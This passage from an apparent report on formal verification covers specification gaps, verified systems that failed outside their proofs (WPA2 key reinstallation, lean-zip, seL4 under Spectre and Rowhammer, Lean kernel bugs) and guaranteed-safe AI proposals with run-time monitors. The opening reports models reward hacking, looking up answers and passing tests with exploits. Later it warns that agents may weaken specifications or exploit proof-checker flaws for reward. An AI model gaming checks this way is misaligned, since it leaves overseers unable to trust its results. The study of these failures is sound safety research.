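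Repairs that Opus looked up had contributed about 55 points to its score, but it lost only 14 when it could no longer look them up, so it could evidently have solved most of those problems itself. It looked them up because that was easier and earned the same score. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports on tasks in which models had to make existing code faster. An AI judge, which the researchers had tuned by checking hundreds of cases by hand, classed 30% of the solutions as exploits. Many of these failed the correctness tests, but 18% of all attempts were exploits that passed them.

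These experiments used tests. Requiring a proof would have stopped some of the exploits. For example, a compiler that has memorised 50 answers can't satisfy a specification that covers every program. But what the proof guarantees depends on the specification, which AI models increasingly write too.

### Translating specifications back into English

Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list, but the formal specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a tool that checks for mismatches between a formal statement and the English requirement behind it.

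They tested the tool on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements in four languages: Dafny, Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. The Dafny pairs come from textbook programs, and the others from the Putnam mathematics competition. In some pairs the requirement and the formal statement agree, and in others one of them has been deliberately changed so that they don't, for example by altering a number or replacing "for all" with "there exists". All 182 mismatched Dafny pairs still pass verification. About a third of all the pairs are correct ones whose formal statement has been reworded without changing its meaning, so that a judge can't do well just by noticing edits.

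The tool, also called claimcheck, uses two AI models. The first translates the formal statement into English without access to the requirement. The second checks whether this translation means the same thing as the requirement. In one example, the requirement was to remove the first element of an array. The first model's translation described an array with its last element missing, and the second model flagged the difference.

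When the researchers let the first model see the requirement, the share of mismatches the tool caught fell by 6 to 9 percentage points. A model that has read "sort a list" tends to interpret what follows as a description of sorting, so it may overlook what is missing.

In Dafny, the tool caught 94.5% of the mismatches and wrongly flagged 8.3% of the correct pairs. In Lean, it caught 88.4% and wrongly flagged about 13%. In Rocq, it caught about 98% but wrongly flagged 22%. Averaged over correct and mismatched pairs, its success rate was between 88% and 93% in the four languages, compared with 80% to 84% for a single model given both sides at once. This advantage depends on the model. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 91% to 95% in a single step, and a two-step version added at most 4 points.

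Some of the mismatches were easy to spot. In Isabelle and Rocq, most of the mismatched specifications were the opposite of the requirement. Real mistakes are likely to be subtler, and real specifications are longer than a single theorem or function.

The tool also takes the written requirement as given, so it can't detect a hazard that the requirement leaves out, such as the warehouse robot's falling stack.

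Mathematicians face the translation problem too. In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a formal version of a problem posed by Paul Erdős. The problem, number 124 in a well-known online list, is whether every large enough whole number is a sum of distinct powers of certain bases. In the formal version, 1 counts as a power of every base. A harder version, from a 1996 paper by Erdős and three co-authors, excludes 1 and needs a different argument, so Aristotle's proof was correct but didn't settle it.

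### Specifications for real software repairs

Bug reports are often longer or less clearly stated than textbook functions and competition problems. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) built formal specifications and proofs for 500 real bug reports and feature requests in *SWE-PROOF*. One report concerned a plotting library that cut off parts of some histograms. The formal specification for this bug requires the plot's frame to contain every point and each side of the frame to touch at least one point. Without the second condition, the frame could be far larger than the histogram.

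Ma and colleagues describe three links that their proofs can't guarantee. The first is the requirement gap between the specification and what people want. The second is between the existing code that the repair uses and the facts that each proof assumes about it. The proofs assume these facts because verifying all of that code would take too long. The third is between the program in the proof and the Python code that runs, because the two are in different languages. The researchers checked these links with many random inputs and with AI auditors that searched for counterexamples.

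They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to repair the 500 problems under different conditions.

| What the model had to work with | Repairs that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| The problem and the code | 85.0% |
| Also a verifier, and instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| A verifier and a correct specification | 94.0–96.2% |

So a correct specification helped a great deal, but one that the model wrote for itself made almost no difference.

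To find out why, the researchers had the model write only the specifications, which AI auditors then examined. Just 56% passed, averaged over three verification systems. The most common problem, in 42.5% of cases, was that the specifications left out part of what the bug report required. The model described some of the relevant functions correctly but omitted others, so a program could satisfy the specification without fixing the bug. The specifications rarely assumed anything false about existing code, excluded valid inputs or allowed a faulty version of a function.

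These omissions were more common when the repair was bad. The model's specification failed the audit 92% of the time when the repair failed the hidden tests, and about half the time when the repair passed. A working program is therefore weak evidence that its specification is complete.

The hidden tests were also incomplete. An auditor looked for new tests that the original developers' repair would pass and the model's would fail. By this stricter standard, the model's unaided success rate fell from 85.0% to 58.2%, so nearly a third of the accepted repairs were flawed.

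In a second collection of 266 tasks, the method failed on 22 in all three verification systems because the specifications couldn't express what the repairs changed. Most of these repairs renamed or moved code, and others changed internal data structures or side effects. The developers evidently cared about these changes, but the specifications only related a function's inputs to its outputs.

### Choosing what to model

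A team that verifies a large system must also decide how much detail to include in its model, since too little hides bugs and too much makes the model impossible to search. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) report in *Specula* that AI agents have no reliable basis for this choice without expert guidance. In the researchers' experience, models written by agents omit important behaviour and also allow states that the system never reaches. For well-known designs, agents tend to copy textbook requirements even where the real system deliberately departs from them. The paper doesn't report how often agents make these mistakes.

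Their own system, Specula, makes the choice in two steps. AI agents first read a system's code, tests, documentation and bug reports to work out its invariants, the properties that must hold in every state. They then model only what could affect an invariant. For a program that stores items in a hash table, the invariant was that no item ever gets lost. The agents modelled the table's individual slots but left out the formula that assigns items to slots, because the invariant doesn't depend on it.

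The agents can identify requirements that differ from the textbook ones. Databases that keep copies on several machines often confirm an entry only after most of the machines have it on disk. MongoDB, a widely used database, can be set to confirm an entry when most machines hold it only in memory, which is faster but riskier. Specula found this in the code's history and wrote a weaker invariant to match.

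To narrow the model gap, Specula compares its models with recordings of the real program and repairs any model that doesn't match. Cheng and colleagues used it on 48 open-source systems, found 249 bugs, and reproduced them all in the actual code. They had reported 89 to the developers, who had so far confirmed 68.

The results show that AI-written specifications can be very useful for finding bugs, but the number of bugs found doesn't indicate which invariants the agents missed, or what they left out of the models as a result. The agents infer what people want partly from the code, so they could also mistake an old error for a deliberate choice.

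### A commercial policy checker

Some companies already rely on translations of this kind. In August 2025, Amazon Web Services released Automated Reasoning checks, which test whether a chatbot's answers agree with a written policy. A company uploads a document, such as its rules on parental leave, and an AI model extracts variables from it, along with rules that connect them in formal logic. Each variable has a name, a type and a description in ordinary language. One might record whether an employee works full-time, and another how many months she has worked there.

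When a user asks the chatbot a question, language models translate the question and the answer into statements about the variables. A solver then checks whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them, or could be true under further conditions. If their translations differ too much, the tool reports that the text is ambiguous. If a sentence is about something the policy has no variable for, the tool reports that it could not translate the sentence.

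This last report is useful because most proof tools don't indicate when something lies outside their vocabulary. But the variables may capture only part of a sentence. In an example from Amazon's documentation, a student says he may hand in his homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether the note is genuine, the tool can find his claim valid. The tool also can't report a missing subject unless somebody mentions it.

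### How often specifications miss the intent

Error rates for specifications vary widely with the task. Amster and colleagues cite a benchmark for verified programming whose makers checked their specifications by hand and found about a tenth too weak and another sixth badly translated. In Ma and colleagues' study of real repairs, 44% failed the audit. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which 66% to 75% of translations from English into a planning language had the wrong meaning. It rates the evidence for most of its main findings as very uncertain, because each finding rests on only one or two studies.

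A checker such as claimcheck could lower these rates considerably. Suppose a quarter of 1,000 specifications are wrong, and the tool performs as it did in Dafny. It would catch about 236 of the 250 wrong ones and raise about 62 false alarms. Of the roughly 700 it approved, about 14, or 2%, would still be wrong. This estimate assumes that real mistakes are as easy to spot as planted ones. They might be harder to spot, especially if developers train models to produce verified programs, because a model in training can earn the same reward by weakening the specification as by improving the program. According to Amster and colleagues, a system called AlphaVerus therefore checks for weak specifications by trying to satisfy each one with a trivial program.

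All these rates come from comparing a specification with something people had already written or built, such as a problem statement or the original developers' repair. This gives researchers an answer to check against, but it can't count requirements that nobody thought of. The rates also count all mistakes equally, whether the missing condition would misplace a histogram or injure somebody. To estimate how often verified systems harm people because of something their specifications left out, researchers would have to follow the systems after release and record what went wrong.

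## Case reports of verified software that failed outside its proof

Researchers have worked out in detail how a few verified systems failed after release. One is WPA2, the protocol most Wi-Fi networks used in the 2010s to stop outsiders from reading their traffic.

### The Wi-Fi handshake

When a laptop joins a Wi-Fi network, it already shares a secret with the router, which both usually derive from the password. They then agree on a fresh session key by exchanging four messages, called the four-way handshake.

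1. The router sends a random number.
2. The laptop sends back a random number of its own. It combines both numbers with the shared secret to calculate the session key.
3. The router calculates the same key and sends a message that only somebody with the key could have produced.
4. The laptop installs the key, which means that it starts using the key to encrypt data, and sends a confirmation. The router then installs the key too.

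In 2005, Changhua He, John Mitchell and three colleagues analysed this handshake with formal methods. *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) explains that they found it produces a strong, secret key even if an attacker alters messages or resends old ones. Their results also covered authentication, meaning that each device can be sure of the other's identity.

Other researchers had proved that WPA2's main encryption methods are secure as long as a counter, called a nonce, never has the same value twice with the same key. To encrypt a packet, the laptop uses the key and the nonce to generate a stream of bits, then flips each bit of the packet where the stream has a 1. The nonce starts at 0 when the laptop installs the key and goes up with every packet, so each packet gets a different stream.

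Suppose, for example, that the laptop uses the stream 0110 for two packets, 1010 and 0011, and sends them as 1100 and 0101. An attacker who can guess that the first packet was 1010 compares it with 1100 and sees that the second and third bits flipped, so the stream must be 0110. Flipping the same bits of 0101 gives him the other packet, 0011, without the key.

Vanhoef (2017) notes in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that for over a decade nobody had found an attack on the handshake other than guessing the password. He and Frank Piessens then found one, in which the attacker sits between the laptop and the router and blocks the fourth message. When the router gets no reply, it resends its third message. The laptop, following the standard, installs the same key again and resets the nonce to 0. It then encrypts its next packets with keystreams it has already used, so the attacker can start decrypting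 them.

Both proved properties held during the attack. The session key stayed secret, and the attacker couldn't impersonate either device in the handshake. But the proofs had no term for installing a key, so they couldn't rule out installing it twice. The proofs about encryption assumed that nonces never repeat, and nobody had proved that the handshake ensured this.

The attack was worst on Linux and on Android 6.0 and later. A remark in the Wi-Fi standard suggests erasing the session key from memory after installing it. The Wi-Fi program on these systems did so, and when the third message arrived again, it installed the erased memory as the key. The device then encrypted its traffic with an all-zero key. About half of all Android devices had this fault at the time. The negotiated key remained secret even in this case, but the device no longer used it to encrypt traffic.

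Vanhoef found the problem while reading code to check a claim about the OpenBSD operating system for another paper. He noticed the function that installs the key and wondered what would happen if the program called it twice. A second call can happen without an attacker, because radio noise can also drown out the fourth message.

### Adding the missing terms

*Modelling of 802.11 4-Way handshake attacks and analysis of security properties* (2020) found that models of devices vulnerable to key reinstallation satisfied every security property that the 802.11 standard requires of the handshake. The researchers checked the models with Tamarin, a tool that tries either to prove a property of a protocol model or to find an attack. They then wrote an additional property, which the vulnerable models violated, and found that enforcing it stopped the attacks.

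Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, kept familiar properties, such as "the session key stays secret", and enlarged the model. Their model distinguishes calculating a key from installing it, and it includes nonces, the resending of lost messages, and a power-saving sleep mode. It also assumes that an attacker who obtains two different messages encrypted with the same key and nonce learns the key. This assumption errs on the safe side, since the real attack doesn't reveal the session key. Under it, installing a key twice makes "the session key stays secret" false, and the attack appears in the model when the researchers leave out the patches.

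So one group repaired the requirements and the other repaired the model. The same flaw can count as a gap in either, as with the Warsaw landing, where the classification depended on what "on the ground" meant.

Even with a predicate for "installed", the 2005 analysis would not have revealed the attack. Cremers and colleagues list three simplifications in that analysis, any one of which would hide the attack. The analysis left out how the encryption behaves. It included only one of the protocol's many counters and assumed that this counter always goes up, which isn't true of devices that follow the standard. It also modelled the handshake as a fixed sequence of steps, although real devices can go back a step when they receive a message again.

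The history of the repairs is a good reason to do the proof anyway. In 2017 Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures and argued informally that they would work. The IEEE, which publishes the standard, adopted a slightly different countermeasure. A year later Vanhoef and Piessens found new versions of the attack that bypassed both. Cremers and colleagues then proved that two countermeasures are enough for the properties they studied. A device must not reset the nonce of a key already in use, and it must delete the key for broadcast messages before going to sleep.

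That proof has about 70 intermediate and main results. Tamarin takes around two hours to prove the ones it can prove automatically, and it spends nearly all of that time showing that the two devices never reuse a nonce, the condition that earlier attempts had left out. In their slides for *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, Medinger, Kiesl and Cremers put the human effort at around 12 person-months, much of it spent understanding the standard, which runs to more than 3,000 pages.

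Proofs have become far easier to produce since then. According to ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), several language models can prove a four-part theorem about a decompression table in about 20 minutes. This should reduce the work of checking a model like the WPA2 one. Proof automation helps less with noticing that the model should include a power-saving feature described in the standard, although AI agents have begun to do that kind of reading too.

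The enlarged model also has limits. An attacker who gets a device to reinstall the broadcast key may be able to replay old broadcasts to it. Cremers and colleagues neither found a way to do this in the patched protocol nor proved it impossible, and it wouldn't violate any property they proved. Their analysis also leaves out side channels (leaks through things like timing or power use) and mistakes in particular products. One such mistake, called Kr00k, made some Wi-Fi chips keep sending data after a device had disconnected. The standard doesn't allow this, so the proof about the standard is still correct.

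### A verified compression library

In early 2026, AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used data-compression library zlib, together with proofs about it. Unlike WPA2's proofs, which were about a design on paper, these were about the program itself. The agents used Lean, a language for writing both programs and computer-checked proofs. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), an essay on the website of Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, reports that the general-purpose model Claude did this with minimal human guidance.

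The main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than 1 gigabyte, at any compression level, and then decompressing the result gives back exactly the original data. There is no deep reason for the size limit; the AI chose one that was enough to complete the proof.

This is a strong theorem, but two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy it, because it doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller. The main theorem also covers only files that lean-zip itself compressed, so it doesn't establish how the program handles a file crafted by an attacker.

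*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt in April 2026 to break lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered or malformed inputs. The tester removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent wouldn't give up early because it knew the code had been verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known attacks against zlib. In 105,823,818 runs, it found no memory faults, such as reading or writing outside an array, in the verified code.

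The agent found a crash in the library's ZIP archive reader, about which nobody had proved any theorems. A ZIP file records the size of the compressed data it contains. The agent made a 156-byte file that recorded this size as several exabytes, or billions of gigabytes. The archive reader requested that much memory without checking the recorded size against the actual size of the file, and the program crashed. The ordinary unzip program makes this check and handles the file without trouble.

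The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every compiled Lean program. To store an array of *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24 bytes, using the extra 24 for its own records. It calculates this sum with 64-bit numbers, which go back to 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If a ZIP file lists a size of 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps round from 2⁶⁴ + 23 to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes but lets the program read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into them, so data from the file can overwrite other parts of memory. The runtime is part of the trusted base, so lean-zip's proofs assume that it works. Every version of Lean 4 up to that time had this fault.

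Checking the stated size against the actual size would have blocked both files. This requirement would have been easy to write, but somebody first had to realize that the archive reader needed one.

It is less clear how much the proofs contributed to the clean result. Lean prevents most memory faults in any program because it normally requires either a proof that an array position exists or a check while the program runs. Lean code with no theorems about compression would have had the same protection. The fuzzing tools also looked mainly for crashes and memory faults, so they tested the language's safety more than the theorem that decompression returns the original data.

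### Testing a verified compiler

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested a theorem more directly in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates code written in the C language into processor instructions, and it has a proof that the translated program behaves as the original requires. The researchers built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. All correct compilers must give such a program the same behaviour, so if the compiled versions behave differently, at least one compiler has an error.

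Over three years, Csmith's developers reported more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. CompCert's mistranslations came from its unverified front end, which prepares the C code for the verified parts. They found bugs in the middle optimisation stages of every other compiler, but none in CompCert's. According to a passage quoted in *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019), by early 2011 the newest version of CompCert was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could not find mistranslations, after about six years of processor time.

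CompCert's developers had responded to the earlier reports by extending the proof to some of the code at fault. Csmith also revealed that CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on some instructions, which have only 16 bits for a number. The verified part of the compiler could therefore produce an instruction that doesn't exist. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected it.

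This is better evidence for verification than the lean-zip experiment, because Yang and colleagues tested verified and unverified compilers in the same way, looking for violations of the property that CompCert's developers had proved.

### What the seL4 proofs assume about hardware

A compiled program runs under an operating system's kernel, which controls the processor and decides which programs may use which parts of memory. In 2009 the developers of seL4, a small kernel, completed a proof that its C code does only what its specification allows. They spent about ten times as long on the proof as on designing and writing the kernel, according to ImperialViolet, and wrote more than 20 lines of proof for every line of C. They later proved that a program running on seL4 can't change or read memory without permission. The proof about reading is harder because secrecy has to be checked by comparing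 pairs of runs.

The developers have openly stated that their proofs assume the processor carries out each instruction as a formal model describes, and that memory keeps whatever the processor last wrote there. The proofs also assume that some start-up code, some short pieces of assembly language, and the instructions that manage the processor's caches (small, fast memories for recently used data) work correctly. The original proof assumed a correct compiler too, but the developers have since removed this assumption for some processors by checking the compiled code against the C code.

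The processor model describes what each instruction does to registers and memory, but not how long it takes. The secrecy proof therefore covers leaks through stored values but not through timing.

Spectre, an attack that researchers made public in January 2018, leaks secrets through timing. Suppose a program contains the rule "if *i* is less than the length of list *A*, look up entry *A*[*i*], then look up the entry of table *B* with that number". The comparison can be slow, so a fast processor predicts the result and carries on. An attacker first supplies many valid values of *i*, which trains the processor to predict that the next one will be valid too. The attacker then supplies a value that points beyond the end of the list, to a secret number, say 83. The processor reads the secret and fetches entry 83 of table *B*. When the comparison shows that the prediction was wrong, the processor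 discards the results, and all registers and memory are as they should be. But entry 83 is still in the cache, so it is faster to read than the other entries. The attacker times how long each entry of *B* takes to read and learns from the fastest one that the secret is 83.

In a model without caches or time, the runs with secrets 83 and 84 end in the same state, so no theorem in the model's vocabulary can distinguish them. Similarly, no formula using only *near* and *fast* could distinguish the two robots with different loads.

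*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* gives the example of an AI-written encryption library that passes every test but contains a branch that depends on the secret key, so its running time reveals something about the key. The essay proposes proving that no branch or memory access depends on the key. Such a proof would catch this fault if the model of execution describes branches and memory accesses. Even then, a program can meet the requirement in its official execution and still leak information during the steps a processor carries out on a wrong guess. Spectre attacks exploit those steps, so the model must describe them too if the proof is to rule out such attacks.

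Rowhammer affects the proofs differently, by making one of their assumptions false. A computer's main memory stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the memory renews all its charges many times a second. Reading one row of memory slightly disturbs the rows next to it. If a program reads the same rows often enough between renewals, bits in a neighbouring row can flip without any program writing to it. In 2014 researchers reported such flips in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. A year later, Google researchers took control of a Linux computer by using this method to flip bits in the tables that record which memory each program may use.

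seL4 keeps tables of this kind too, and a flipped bit in one of them could give a program access to memory that belongs to another. The kernel would have made no mistake, and the theorem would still be true, because it applies only where memory keeps what the processor wrote. With Spectre, by contrast, all the assumptions about values can hold while the secret leaks.

This difference affects how each failure can be repaired. Error-correcting memory and more frequent memory refreshes make harmful bit flips rarer, which can make the assumption behind the proofs true again, or nearly so, without changing the proofs. Timing leaks require a richer model and new mechanisms. seL4's developers have designed a set of mechanisms called time protection, which clears or divides up the caches when the processor switches between programs. But this works only if the hardware lets the kernel clear everything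 that affects timing, and manufacturers rarely guarantee that in their processor manuals.

### Bugs in the proof checker

In all the cases so far, the theorems were true. A fault in a proof checker is more basic, because the checker may then certify a false theorem.

On 25 July 2026, somebody published a Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every step of a proof, accepted the proof and listed no additional assumptions. Nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted it.

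*Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) describes the fault. Lean's values have types, and some types are structures with several fields. In one unusual kind of definition, the kernel failed to check that an expression for extracting a field was being applied to a structure of the right type. Lean also identifies expressions by short codes called hashes. By constructing two expressions with the same hash, an attacker could make the kernel treat a value of one type as a value of another. The attacker could then derive a contradiction, and from that any statement. Brossard used the fault to prove that 0 = 1. An attacker could also have used it to prove that the warehouse robot is never near and fast, even if it sometimes is.

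A programmer traced the bug on 28 July, de Moura submitted a repair the same day, and a corrected test version of Lean came out on 29 July. Users could recheck older proofs with the new kernel, and the valid ones would pass. Nobody had to reconsider what the theorems meant or what people wanted from them, so the problem was far easier to fix than the one in WPA2, which took several attempts over three years and a new model of the protocol.

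It is also unlikely to happen by accident, since a proof written in good faith wouldn't contain two expressions built to have the same hash. But AI agents rewarded for accepted proofs might search for such tricks, and de Moura expects more cases because AI systems are good at exploiting faults of this kind.

A later bug in Lean shows why it matters what a proof relies on. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes the bug, which was in a function that extracts part of a string. If the starting position is enormous, the function's logical definition gives an empty string, but its compiled version returned the whole string. Lean has an optional command that accepts the result of running compiled code as part of a proof. Trail of Bits used it to prove that the same string was both empty and not empty, and from this contradiction derived Fermat's Last Theorem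 in a few lines. Lean's kernel worked correctly. Lean's list of the proof's assumptions included an extra axiom that stood for the compiler, so a careful reader could have seen the weak point, whereas the false Collatz proof had no such sign.

### What a handful of cases can establish

If a proof is correct and its assumptions hold, any failure must lie outside it, so it is unsurprising that the failures in WPA2 and lean-zip did. The cases do provide evidence that the proofs are correct. WPA2's handshake kept its key secret throughout the attacks. Csmith found no mistranslation in CompCert's verified optimisation stages, while it found bugs in the same stages of every other compiler it tested.

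These cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because people write about a verified system when it fails in an interesting way and seldom when it runs for ten years without trouble. Testers also look where they expect to find bugs. The 105.8 million runs of lean-zip don't give a probability of failure either, because the fuzzers deliberately generated strange files rather than a random sample of the files that people open or that attackers will send.

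Selection also makes failures look rarer than they are, because nobody can report a failure before noticing it. Between the 2005 analysis of the handshake and 2017, the only known attack on the handshake was password guessing. Throughout those years, nearly any device that followed the standard could have installed the same key twice.

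## Proposals for guaranteed-safe AI and the objections to them

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that above some level of capability, developers should have to show that an AI system is safe before they release it. They want to avoid discovering the faults of powerful systems years after release, as happened with the Wi-Fi security protocol WPA2. They point out that about a quarter of the bridges from the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later cut the rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

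### A guarantee with three components

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" defines a guaranteed-safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative guarantee, which a verifier produces from a safety specification and a world model. The guarantee may be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges on such a limit as computing increases. The AI system can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier only has to establish that the network's outputs satisfy the specification.

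The definition also requires the world model to cover every effect that the specification's terms make relevant. Under this requirement, the warehouse designers would have to model falling loads only if they added "no load falls on anybody" to their specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues also state the definition mathematically.

- A policy π gives the probabilities of the system's next action, given everything it has observed and done so far.
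- A world model *m* takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next.
- A specification φ takes a policy and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1.
- A verifier calculates or estimates φ(π, *m*).

The system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range. None of these functions takes the real world as an input. The mathematical version also omits the requirement about relevant effects, so even a model with a single state in which nothing happens could qualify. People have to judge whether *m* covers enough.

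### Who chooses the terms

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. Their descriptions mostly show who chooses the vocabulary at each level, though they don't discuss the question.

| Level | World model | Who chooses the vocabulary | What grounds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data carry the assumptions | Nobody explicitly | Whatever the data happen to record |
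| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The training process | Fit to the data |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models | The training process, with scientists' models as a check | Data, and agreement with those models |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Experts, who accept or reject each variable | Data and the experts' judgement |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | Physicists for the laws, designers for the abstract terms | Experiments, and observations of what is present |
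| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | The specification's authors | The system's own inputs and outputs |

An ontology mismatch is most likely at levels 1 and 2, where training produces the variables. At level 3, experts can read the model, but they may find it easier to spot a wrong number than a missing variable. An expert who audits the warehouse model will probably see that 2 m/s is too slow for a running worker, but may not notice that the model has no equation for tipping.

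Level 5 ranks highest because a bad model can't undermine the guarantee, but few useful properties hold in every possible world. A proof at this level could show that the controller orders the robot to brake when the reading is low, but not that the robot is never near and fast, because in some possible worlds the brakes don't work. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore expect designers to mix levels, with strict models of sensors and looser ones of social life.

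They rank specifications in the same way.

| Level | Specification | Who chooses the vocabulary | What grounds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nobody | Nothing |
| 1 | Human judges rate the system by intuition | Each judge, without stating it | The judges' own perception |
| 2 | Ordinary language, which a black-box AI system interprets | The authors of the text | The AI system's reading of the words |
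| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Engineers | Sensors and measurements |
| 4 | Logical formulas with neural networks as predicates | Engineers, who name the predicates | The networks and their training data |
| 5 | Formal parts that AI writes and people audit | AI systems, subject to human approval | Whatever each part refers to, as the auditors understand it |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | Experts, with great effort | Explicit definitions in measurable terms |
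| 7 | Everything people might want, in all contexts | In effect, everybody | Nobody has described how |

At level 4, an engineer can write "never harm a person" as a logical formula and train one network to recognise harm and another to recognise people. The formula is easy to read, but a proof that a system satisfies it protects people only as far as the networks recognise both correctly, as with Xie and colleagues' stop-sign detector. Level 7 would close the requirement gap by definition, but nobody knows how to reach it.

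Designers can sometimes avoid a difficult predicate by specifying the whole system instead of its parts. Nobody can write down what makes a camera image show a pedestrian, but "the car doesn't hit anybody" is a fairly clear statement about positions and movements. The designers then don't need to specify the detector, but they do need a world model that covers how often it misses people. The problem of grounding "pedestrian" therefore moves from the specification to the model.

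### Allowing for the unknown

A world model doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen, because true limits on what can happen may be enough for the proof. For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model give a set of possible behaviours for each person, and that the verifier check the specification against every one. The warehouse designers did this when they assumed people could walk in any direction at up to 2 m/s. Nora Ammann, who contributed to the proposal and answered its critics in 2025, gives the example of a model that shows a temperature is below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value.

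These sets can cover uncertainty about a variable's value, but they leave out any variable the designers didn't know mattered. The designers could include every possible walking speed and still not describe a worker who pulls a box from the bottom of the stack. They could widen the set until it allowed anything to happen, but then they couldn't prove anything useful.

A second safeguard is run-time monitoring, in which software compares the model's predictions with sensor readings. If they disagree, a trustworthy back-up system takes over, because some systems, such as a car on a motorway, can't safely just switch off. Ammann describes a version with two controllers that doesn't require a proof that the more capable one is always safe. The verifier only has to show that, for the next couple of steps, the simpler back-up controller could still bring the system back to safety. When it can no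 longer show this, the back-up takes over.

A monitor in the warehouse could detect a worker running at 5 m/s, because the model includes a prediction about speed. The model has no prediction about the load, so the monitor can't check the load directly. It might detect a fall indirectly, since a robot that has just lost its load is lighter and may slow down faster than the model predicts, but only after the boxes have fallen.

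Designers can also limit how long a guarantee has to last. They can verify a system for a fixed period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple formula for the effect of errors in the model. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and a proof covers *n* steps, then the specification holds in the real world with a probability of at least

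(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, the guaranteed minimum probability is about 37%. The warehouse robot takes ten readings a second, so 1,000 steps take 100 seconds. The true probability may be much higher, because an error in the model doesn't always lead to a violation. The formula assumes that ε limits the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. If ε only limits the overall chance of an error at each step, the guaranteed minimum is 1 − *n*ε, which here is 0.

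To guarantee 99% over an eight-hour shift of 288,000 steps, the designers would need an ε of about one in 29 million. They could try to establish this with 95% confidence by observing about 86 million independent steps, or 300 shifts, without an error. A company could collect that much data, but the result would depend on what counts as an error.

Some unmodelled variables affect the modelled ones. Oil on the floor lengthens the braking distance, so the robot's speed departs from the prediction and the step counts as an error. But if nobody spills oil during those 300 shifts, the estimate of ε won't allow for it. Other unmodelled variables do not affect the modelled ones. When a stack topples during braking, *d* and *v* may still behave as the model predicts, and the step counts as correct. The designers could find that ε is practically 0 in a warehouse where loads regularly fall on people.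 The formula would still hold, because the robot would never be both near and fast.

### Defining harm

Perhaps the specification should forbid harm itself, so that nobody has to list every hazard, but this requires a formal definition of harm. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) quote a philosopher who called the notion "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it. They think causal models can define harm adequately.

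A causal model consists of variables and equations for how some of them affect others. Beckers and colleagues add a special variable for the outcome and give each possible outcome a utility, a number for how good it is. The model also has a default utility, which serves as the standard for comparison. An event harms somebody if it meets two conditions:

1. The actual outcome has a lower utility than the default.
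2. The event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

To test whether an event caused an outcome, one replaces the event with an alternative, holds chosen other variables at their actual values, and checks whether the outcome changes. The answer can depend on which variables are held fixed. In one of their examples, a military drone bombs a camp by mistake and kills the refugees there. Rebels were about to attack the same camp and would have killed everyone anyway, which suggests that the drone didn't harm the refugees. But the rebels killed nobody, because the bomb fell first. If one holds that fact fixed and removes the bomb, the refugees survive, so the bomb caused their deaths.

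This works only if the model has a variable for whether the rebels killed anybody. If it has variables only for the bomb, the rebels' plan and the deaths, then removing the bomb while keeping the plan fixed still leaves the refugees dead, so the bomb alone doesn't count as the cause. A proof that the drone harms nobody could therefore succeed or fail depending on how much detail somebody used to describe the attack.

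People also have to agree on the default. In another example, a patient dies because an AI system overlooked an operable tumour, although the system is more accurate than doctors overall. The family's default is what a human doctor would probably have achieved, while the hospital considers only what could have happened under the best available policy, which was to use the system. Beckers and colleagues see a strength of their definition in showing where the two sides disagree.

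A companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), extends the definition to amounts of harm. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) proposes a rival definition, which compares an action with a default action instead of a default utility. It objects that the Beckers definition counts some harmless actions as harmful because it leaves so much freedom over which variables to keep fixed. Dalrymple and colleagues call the Beckers definition an appealing starting point, but say that applying it in a complex world model is "to put it mildly, a challenge". Even in the warehouse, an injury from a falling load would count as harm only if the outcome variable included it.

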